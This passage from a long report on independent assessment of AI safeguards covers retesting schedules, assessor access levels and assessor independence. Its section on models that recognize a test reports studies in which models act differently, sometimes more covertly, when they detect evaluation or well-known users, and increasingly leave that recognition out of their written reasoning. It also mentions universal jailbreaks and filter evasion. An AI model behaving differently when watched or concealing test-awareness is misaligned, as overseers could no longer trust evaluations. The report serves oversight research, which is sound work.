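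Brundage and colleagues would set a separate review frequency for each thing the assessor checks. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so they might need only annual or semiannual reviews. Releases and incidents would trigger their own reviews, and automated tools would constantly monitor live settings and user behavior. This seems a better use of scarce experts than keeping them on site to watch things that rarely change. Unannounced visits are more useful for checking an account-review queue, which a company could tidy up before an expected audit, than for testing a filter, which it can't make much harder to break overnight.

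### How long a weakness lasts

A simple formula shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose assessments come every T months, and each has a probability d of finding a particular weakness. A weakness that appears at a random time exists for T/2 months, on average, before the first assessment. It takes 1/d assessments on average to find it, so 1/d − 1 of them miss it, and each miss adds T months. The average time until an assessor finds the weakness is therefore

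T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The table gives this average in months.

| Schedule | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 54 | 18 | 7.3 |
| Quarterly | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Monthly | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

If each assessment has a 50% chance of finding the weakness, assessors take an average of 18 months to find it with yearly assessments and 4.5 months with quarterly ones. Repairing it takes additional time. By the same formula, ISO surveillance audits would do little about jailbreaks. Even if an auditor who never attacked the filter had a 5% chance of discovering a weakness in it, yearly audits would take an average of 19.5 years to find it. In practice, an attacker would probably find it first, or the developer would replace the filter.

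The improvement from 18 months to 4.5 comes from doing four times as much work. Suppose the assessor divides the yearly assessment into four short ones that together have the same 50% chance of finding the weakness. Each then has about a 16% chance, and the weakness lasts 17.4 months on average, barely less than 18. So splitting an annual assessment into quarters doesn't give a developer most of the benefit of quarterly assessment. Continuous assessment has an advantage over short visits because assessors who stay don't have to spend part of each visit relearning the system.

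Triggers help when the developer's changes create the weaknesses. If a release introduces a weakness and the assessor tests that release at once, the initial wait of T/2 disappears. With d = 0.5 and the next regular assessment three months later, the average wait falls from 4.5 months to 3.

The formula assumes that an assessor who missed a weakness last time has the same chance of finding it next time. That is optimistic if the assessor repeats the same tests. Suppose those tests always find half of all weaknesses and never find the other half. The average d is still 0.5, but the second half will go undetected no matter how many assessments are done. The assessor can reduce this problem by changing methods between rounds, and the developer can help by occasionally bringing in a different team.

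### Problems with repeated assessment

A developer that fixes only what an assessor reports may end up with safeguards that work against the assessor's tests but few other attacks. This risk is real because the developer has to see an attack to fix it. For instance, OpenAI improved its monitoring by measuring it against the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. A better score on those jailbreaks shows that the fix worked on known attacks, but is weaker evidence that it will work on new ones.

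Anthropic's redesign shows that a developer can use a single finding to fix a broader weakness. An assessor can check whether a developer has done this by withholding some attacks at first. Suppose the assessor finds 20 related attacks and reports 10. If the repaired filter blocks those 10 but only two of the others, the developer has patched the examples without fixing the cause. The assessor should then report the rest promptly, because withholding them leaves users exposed.

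Repeated contact with developers can also lead assessors to help design the safeguards they test. AISI says its experts work closely with developers to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. An assessor that suggests a fix and then tests it is partly judging its own idea. Certification bodies avoid this by keeping the roles separate. DQS, for example, says in *ISO 42001 explained* that it assesses and certifies a client's management system but does not design or implement it.

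A strict separation would lose much of what made the 2025 work useful, because OpenAI's engineers learned from talking directly to the people who had broken their safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to have one team help with repairs and another, which had no part in them, do the final retest. Charnock et al. similarly suggest that, in long-term assessments, the assessors' colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings.

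Repeated assessment also takes much more of assessors' time. An ISO certificate might take three weeks for the main audit and one week for each of two surveillance audits, a total of five weeks over three years. Quarterly assessments of three weeks each would take 36 weeks over the same period, about seven times as long. People who can break a leading developer's safeguards are also much scarcer than management-system auditors.

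AISI tests in tiers, starting with automated tests to save experts' time. An assessor could repeat these automated tests after every update, but in 2024 AISI called it an open question how far its quick tests could replace the slower ones.

Iterative assessment also makes companies harder to compare. OpenAI built special test configurations for AISI in response to AISI's earlier findings. This made testing more productive, but no other company faced the same test. Even within one company, attacks may fail more often in the third round because the safeguards improved, because testers ran out of ideas, or because they had less access.

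Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process so that results are comparable. They also want auditors to choose their own methods, because fixed methods could lock in immature practices. An assessor could combine comparability with flexibility by running the same private tests in every round and at every company, then spending the rest of the time on new attacks. The private tests are useful only while developers haven't trained on them, so Brundage and colleagues ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on them without the auditors' consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests that would later reveal whether a model had learned from them.

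### Where certification is still useful

Most organizations that use AI will never have outside experts attacking their safeguards every quarter. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023). A hospital choosing between 12 suppliers of scheduling software can't investigate all of them, but it can at least use certificates to see which ones had working procedures for managing AI at their last audit.

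Certification can also support iterative assessment at the largest developers. An auditor could certify that a developer has a written plan for retesting its safeguards, that a named person is responsible for it, and that the last four retests took place on time. These facts change slowly, and an auditor can check them without knowing how to break a filter.

Brundage and colleagues propose going further with "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organization that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements for its approval must apply to have the approval amended.

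It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification in AI. If every small update suspended the certificate, it would rarely be valid. If only a new model did, the certificate would stay valid even after a quiet settings change like the one that made the imaginary company's 98% figure obsolete. The EU's exception for changes documented in advance offers a partial solution. A developer and its certifier could agree beforehand that retraining a filter on new examples leaves the certificate in force as long as the filter still passes a set test, but that giving an agent access to email suspends it. They would also need to list events outside the developer's control that would suspend it, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak.

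## How much access does an assessor need?

Before an assessment starts, the developer and the assessor have to agree on what the assessor may see. How much access the assessor needs depends on which questions about the safeguards it has to answer.

### Four levels of access

The table applies four levels of access to the imaginary company with the biological-weapons filter.

| Access | What the assessor can find out | What stays hidden |
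|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether requests get through, and which products the filter covers | Which layer stopped a request, how often the filter blocks real users by mistake, and how staff respond |
| A private interface, with safeguards switched off or filter scores visible | What the model would answer without the filter, and how narrowly the filter caught each request | Whether the live product has the same settings, and whether anyone acts on alerts |
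| Model internals and training checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Whether refusal training removed dangerous knowledge or only hid it, and whether the model recognizes tests | Whether the filter covers every product, and whether staff follow procedures |
| Documents, logs, staff and live internal systems | False alarms among real users, review delays, changed settings, skipped approvals, and the controls on internal agents | Whether the safeguards would survive a new attack, unless the assessor also tests them |

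Most attackers face the public product, so they could exploit any weakness an assessor finds there. But if every request fails, it could be because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it has the knowledge but refuses, or because a filter blocked the requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on how fast customers can send requests may keep the sample too small to be statistically useful.

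A private interface can separate these explanations by showing the assessor the filter's scores. Suppose the filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two requests score 0.98 and 0.52. A member of the public would see the same refusal both times, but the assessor would see that the second request nearly got through.

Some private interfaces also show the probability of each word the model might write next. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" when asked to approve a dangerous action. An assessor who sees only the answers would have to ask 10,000 times, on average, to get one "yes". An assessor who also sees the probabilities can find that chance by asking once. Seeing the probabilities helps much less with long answers, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

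An assessor with access to a model's internals can train it further and check whether harmful capabilities return. If a little extra training makes the model give expert help with a pathogen, refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. That is a serious finding if customers can train the model themselves or if someone might steal it. It matters less if the model stays on the company's servers behind a good filter.

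None of the seven questions about a deployed safeguard strictly requires access to internals, and five depend on documents, logs or staff. A developer could therefore offer deep access to its model and still leave most of them unanswered.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) started much of the current debate by arguing that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which covers only a system's inputs and outputs. "White-box" access adds the model's internals and the ability to train it further, and "grey-box" access adds only part of that. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results.

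They argue that a black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of what users might type. The auditor also can't test parts of the system separately, such as a filter apart from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct its system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Access to a model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers, while white-box access lets them check whether the user's politics can be predicted from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that if the user's politics can't be predicted this way, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't pandering than matching answers are. They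 acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

Some auditors disagreed. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a mathbabe post by someone who does black-box audits for a living, says the paper shows what happens when academics write about work that mostly takes place outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, and notes that it works on any kind of model and that the results reflect how the system would actually behave.

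The two sides are partly talking about different audits. An auditor who sees only a hiring tool's outputs can still learn a lot about whether it rejects more women than men. But a safeguard has to hold against inputs nobody has thought of yet, so the objection about untried inputs is much more serious for a safeguard audit.

Assessors don't always need white-box access to find flaws. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Deeper access is more valuable when testers find nothing, because a safeguard that survives stronger attacks deserves more confidence. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing that.

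### Three proposed access levels

To make such disclosures easier, the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes three standard levels of access for testing a model's dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, written reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without refusal training, and the ability to switch filters off | The model's standing instructions and tools, how its safeguards work and perform, topics in the training data, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
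| AL2 | Adds training on the assessor's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds more detailed settings and a description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to the model's internals and to the filters | Adds full internal test reports, filter thresholds and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

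Even AL1 gives an assessor much more access than a customer gets. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results. It links these levels to the EU code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper says AL2 is clearly feasible for developers.

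Time may be the easiest part of access to neglect. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, although the EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. An evaluator with a week can try standard methods but will rarely have time to build new ones or rerun a test that went wrong. Evaluators also need time to read the internal reports they are given, which may run to thousands of pages.

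None of the three levels includes interviews with staff or access to live internal systems. A developer could provide AL3 without letting the assessor interview its account reviewers or access the monitors on its internal agents.

### Models that recognize a test

Outside testing relies on a model treating the assessor like any other user. A study published in August 2026 by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce casts doubt on that assumption. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models identical tasks presented as coming from 280 users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the public. The setup was realistic because Anthropic's coding tool can show the model the email address on a user's account.

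With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It also graded answers slightly more harshly. Its average refusal rate on borderline requests did not change.

These differences are small, but some individuals produced larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues repeated most of the tasks on another company's model, GLM-5.2. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, one of the organizations that tests AI companies' monitoring, produced the second-largest shift in that model.

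The averages probably overstate the effect a typical assessor would see, since Zhong and colleagues chose the Claude models and tasks partly because these had shown effects in a pilot. Tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed cheating, produced no detectable effect in the pilot.

More worryingly, when the user appeared to be Askell, the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning less than 3% of the time, compared with 30% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the latest models still behaved differently, but an assessor who reads their reasoning may see no sign that they have recognized anyone.

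An assessor can hide its identity by using an ordinary account, but disguising a test is harder. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. When they removed its remarks about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An assessor with only black-box access could not have edited the reasoning, and would have underestimated the problem by almost half if it had relied on the lower figure.

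Access to a model's internal activity can reveal evidence that its written reasoning leaves out. According to Apollo Research, in Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed signs that it recognized one without saying so 6.5% of the time.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better, but Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that it may also comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. Tests can therefore understate or overstate how well refusal training works. A separate filter that only scores text is probably less affected, so the problem is most serious for internal agents, where the assessor wants to know how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

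Assessors could instead study real use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies and wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models show no sign of detecting a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Assessors will probably need both testing and samples of real use, and the samples require access to the developer's logs.

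### Access parity and access to people

Anthropic could check whether a model recognized tests without saying so because its own researchers had the right tools. Access parity means giving an assessor the same access as the employees who do the equivalent internal work. Apollo Research would make this the default, and a developer giving less would have to show that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked just as well. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues extend parity to internal systems, staff and documents. Assessors could also ask for anything else they needed, and the developer would have to explain any refusal.

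Parity with employees saves the two sides from having to list every useful file in advance, but it doesn't give assessors access to anything employees can't see or use. By OpenAI's account, its own researchers couldn't use the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack either, so keeping it from METR's investigators was consistent with parity. If a company's safety team can't see the account-review queue, parity wouldn't let an outsider see it either. Assessors therefore need a guaranteed minimum level of access as well as parity.

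Assessors also need help from people who know the systems. An employee who has worked on a monitor for a year knows better than a newcomer with the same access where it tends to fail. METR said one flaw it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He is exaggerating, but at the imaginary company, only interviews explained the missing approvals.

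Employees are also an imperfect source. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations where the assessor can't see them. An assessor should check what employees say against the logs, and ask them about anything in the logs that looks odd.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much access can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's assessors also had extensive nonpublic data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The reviews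 covered different sections, so they don't show how much the extra data mattered.

Even very good access may not settle a question. In its related assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, a problem that no amount of private access can solve.

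### Developers' objections

Developers' most serious worry is theft, since someone who steals a model can run it without the company's filters. Assessors are also targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

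Working at the developer's offices reduces this risk. The assessor can use a company laptop in a secure room, so no passwords or model files have to leave the building. For remote work, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the assessor's analysis on the developer's servers without releasing the model. However, some of the results could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues also propose a process for settling disputes over particular requests, but it is unclear who would have the final say.

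Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an assessor can overhear a conversation at lunch and remember it. Charnock and colleagues recommend vetting assessors, logging what they open, checking material before it leaves, and keeping assessors away from unrelated teams. European Central Bank inspectors already work under similar controls, in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. In some American patent cases, experts read source code on secured computers while the other side logs every inspection.

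These precautions can conflict with the assessor's own need for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators must protect their private tests. If an assessor runs those tests on a company laptop, the company may be able to copy and train on them. Detailed logs also show the developer which weaknesses the assessor is pursuing. One solution would be to show the logs only to the developer's security staff, not to the teams under assessment. Technical tools that hide each side's data from the other could also help, but Charnock and colleagues say in their January paper that these tools need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

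Cooling-off periods are meant to stop assessors from taking secrets to a new employer. For a year after leaving the job, certain senior American bank examiners can't accept pay from a bank they examined. AI companies are more worried about competitors, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an assessor can join one. They argue that with strict enough rules, assessors might pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. But a waiting period doesn't stop an assessor who stays in the same job from carrying secrets between two rivals they visit in one year. Using separate teams for rival companies would help, but it would take more of the few people who can do this work. Long waiting periods might also discourage some of those people from becoming assessors.

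Assessments also take up employees' time, since someone has to vet the assessors, set up their accounts and answer questions. Standard contracts and a single point of contact would reduce this work, much of which resembles hiring a new employee. The time required seems a weak objection from a large company that sets up accounts for new staff every week, but a stronger one from a small developer with only a few engineers who understand its safeguards.

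Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An AI developer might fear that an assessor's notes will also end up in a lawsuit. The assessor can promise to warn the developer of any legal demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but neither promise binds the court. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would protect the developer but harm the public, because the assessments most worth reading would be the most likely to go unpublished.

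They accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover wrongdoing would provide little assurance. But while assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites outside assessors in takes on legal risks that its more secretive competitors avoid, and better security won't remove that disadvantage.

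## What keeps an assessor independent?

An assessor with an employee's access faces some of an employee's pressures. The assessor works beside the people whose safeguards may turn out to be poor, and needs the company's goodwill to be given access again. An independent assessor can reach an unwelcome conclusion and publish it without being worse off for it. Nobody can observe that freedom directly, but most of the things that threaten it leave records that outsiders can check.

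### Eight parts of independence

| Part | What to ask | How it can bias the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Who picked the assessor, and who can replace it? | The developer can pick an assessor with a reputation for leniency |
| Payment | Who pays, and does the fee depend on the findings? | The assessor may soften a report to keep the client |
| Other business | What else does the assessor sell to the developer, or get from it free? | A harsh report on a small contract could cost the assessor a large one |
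| Shareholdings | Do the assessor, its staff or its donors own part of the developer or a rival? | The findings change what their shares are worth |
| Job moves | Which staff came from the developer, and which hope to work there? | People may go easy on former colleagues or a future employer |
| Social ties | Which staff have partners, relatives or close friends at the developer? | Criticism has a personal cost |
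| Scope | Who decided what the assessor would examine? | The assessor may give honest answers to harmless questions |
| Text | Who can edit, delay or block the report? | The public may read only what the developer accepts |

An assessor can be independent in one respect but not in another. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture could easily survive losing one client, so it may not be dependent in Anthropic's sense, but the partner who manages the account might still care a great deal about keeping it.

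Rules about personal conflicts of interest are easy to write too narrowly. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that evaluate AI, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it allows donors to evaluators to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then leaves the company and founds an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

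Rules that covered the few years before an assessment, the year after it, and the assessor's close relatives would catch most of this. The hope of being invited back would still give any assessor a reason to be lenient.

A developer can also influence an assessment by helping to set its scope, supplying information for it or editing its text. For example, the questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the Hugging Face investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. For its September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

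Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence that these arrangements matter comes from audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

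Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit in 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

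The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. Random assignment: The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Central payment: Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Re-checks: Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
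4. Pay for accuracy: In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To see how honest the old system was, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of the other plants. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the re-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

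The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under the old and new systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems, those under the new one were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. They compared audits within each firm because more honest firms might have been keener to join the new system, which would have made it look better than it was.

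Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

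Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Two of them may have had effects of their own, since reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors under the old system seem to have become more accurate after a surprise re-check. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. A reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors weren't randomly assigned. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip the measurements.

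They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. But the trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same firms reported differently under different arrangements, which is the most important result for AI. The people hadn't changed, so the integrity of an assessor's staff, which its defenders often cite, isn't enough to guarantee honest reports. The old system's three-year limit meant that auditors were replaced regularly, but this didn't keep reports honest either, presumably because each new auditor also wanted more work.

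Re-checks of the kind used in emissions testing would only partly work for AI safeguards. Two competent teams that measure the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers, but two honest red teams may get very different results because one happens to think of a better attack. It would be unfair to punish the first team for missing an attack that the second one found. A second team could still usefully repeat the routine parts of an assessment, such as running the same test requests on the same version or drawing another sample of restored accounts.

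Paying assessors for accuracy has the same problem, since it requires a correct answer to compare against. A bonus for every weakness found would encourage assessors to search hard, but also to exaggerate what they found, whereas the Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for matching the re-check.

The people doing the re-checks also need to be independent of the first team. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks never competed with the auditors for the same plants. AI evaluators have closer ties to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that one METR board member was previously a founding advisor at Transluce, and that many evaluation groups grew out of the same network of donors. If METR and Transluce checked each other's work, they might still miss the same problems.

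Random assignment would be the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and few organizations have tested a developer's internal monitoring. Suppose six teams in the world can do a particular assessment. If three have disqualifying ties to the developer and two are busy, only one is available to assign. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. That requirement would leave even fewer candidates.

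Frequent reassignment would also waste time. A Gujarat auditor could measure a plant's pollution in a day, but an AI assessor may need weeks just to learn how a company's monitoring works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client. Central payment is easier to copy because it requires no extra experts, though someone would have to run the pool.

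Even if all of this worked, honest reports might not improve safeguards much. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. An assessor can't shut down a developer that volunteers for an assessment, so the developer might accept a bad report rather than pay for better safeguards.

### Credit ratings, aircraft, nuclear plants and banks

Like the auditors under Gujarat's old system, credit-rating agencies are paid by the companies whose debt they rate, and investors rely on those ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this arrangement. In one, Griffin and Tang examined a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

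Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit the Gujarat results. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to require payment upfront, which made it harder for a company to withhold the fee over a disappointing rating. Companies could still take their next deal to a different agency.

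The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking in aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. Boeing employed the people who acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the flight-control software involved in both crashes activated by mistake. FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

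The Boeing staff had better access than an outside assessor is likely to get, but their careers depended on the company whose plane they were checking. Their closest equivalent in AI is the internal teams that the White House Accord asks companies to set up. That similarity is a good reason for the Accord to require an outside auditor as well.

Resident nuclear inspectors are a closer model for embedded assessment, and Charnock and colleagues cite them as a precedent. They work at the plant, but the government chooses and pays them, which removes the most obvious conflicts of interest but doesn't guarantee vigilance. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel over several years while resident inspectors worked on site. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002. The nuclear regulator's own inspector general later found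 that the regulator had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost. One near-disaster isn't enough to judge the whole system, since inspectors may have prevented others.

Banking provides a fairer comparison because many state-chartered American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both under the same rules. In 2014 the economist Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the economists found no evidence that hopes of a banking job explained the state examiners' leniency. Assessors working for a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals might likewise be lenient, even with nothing personal to gain.

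### The dispute over METR

METR is the assessor Amodei named when he promised to let outsiders into Anthropic, so most of the argument about independence in AI has been about METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," mainly because of social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to step aside.

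Embedding assessors in a company could strengthen such ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that assessors may come to see things as the company does. Chiodo said this happens as auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends.

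Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments but accepts free use of their models, which is the main thing those companies sell. OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation covered a cost of the work, so METR gained little from them. Credits for METR's general research are more like a grant, because they free up money for other things.

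The influence of donors is harder to judge. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the research organization RAND. The program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. An indirect donor has much less influence than a client who can cancel a contract, though METR would presumably find it awkward to lose the goodwill of its field's biggest funder.

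Another weakness is METR's size, about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. This mainly limits how much METR can examine, but it also affects independence, because a small team has to rely on the company's summaries of whatever it can't examine itself.

Gyges gives the least weight to Anthropic's power to end METR's access at any time. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this power deserves more weight, since the new system tested there took away the plants' power to replace their auditors. METR has the right to publish its findings, but if it published something too harsh, Anthropic could invite someone else next time.

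Other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to the movement. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, but the marriage would still be a conflict of interest in any future METR assessment of OpenAI.

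These objections describe opposite biases. Friends at a company, or donors who own part of it, would tend to make an assessor lenient. Someone who came to the field through effective altruism may already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and might read ambiguous evidence as more alarming than it is. The two biases could partly cancel out, but not reliably.

### The replies

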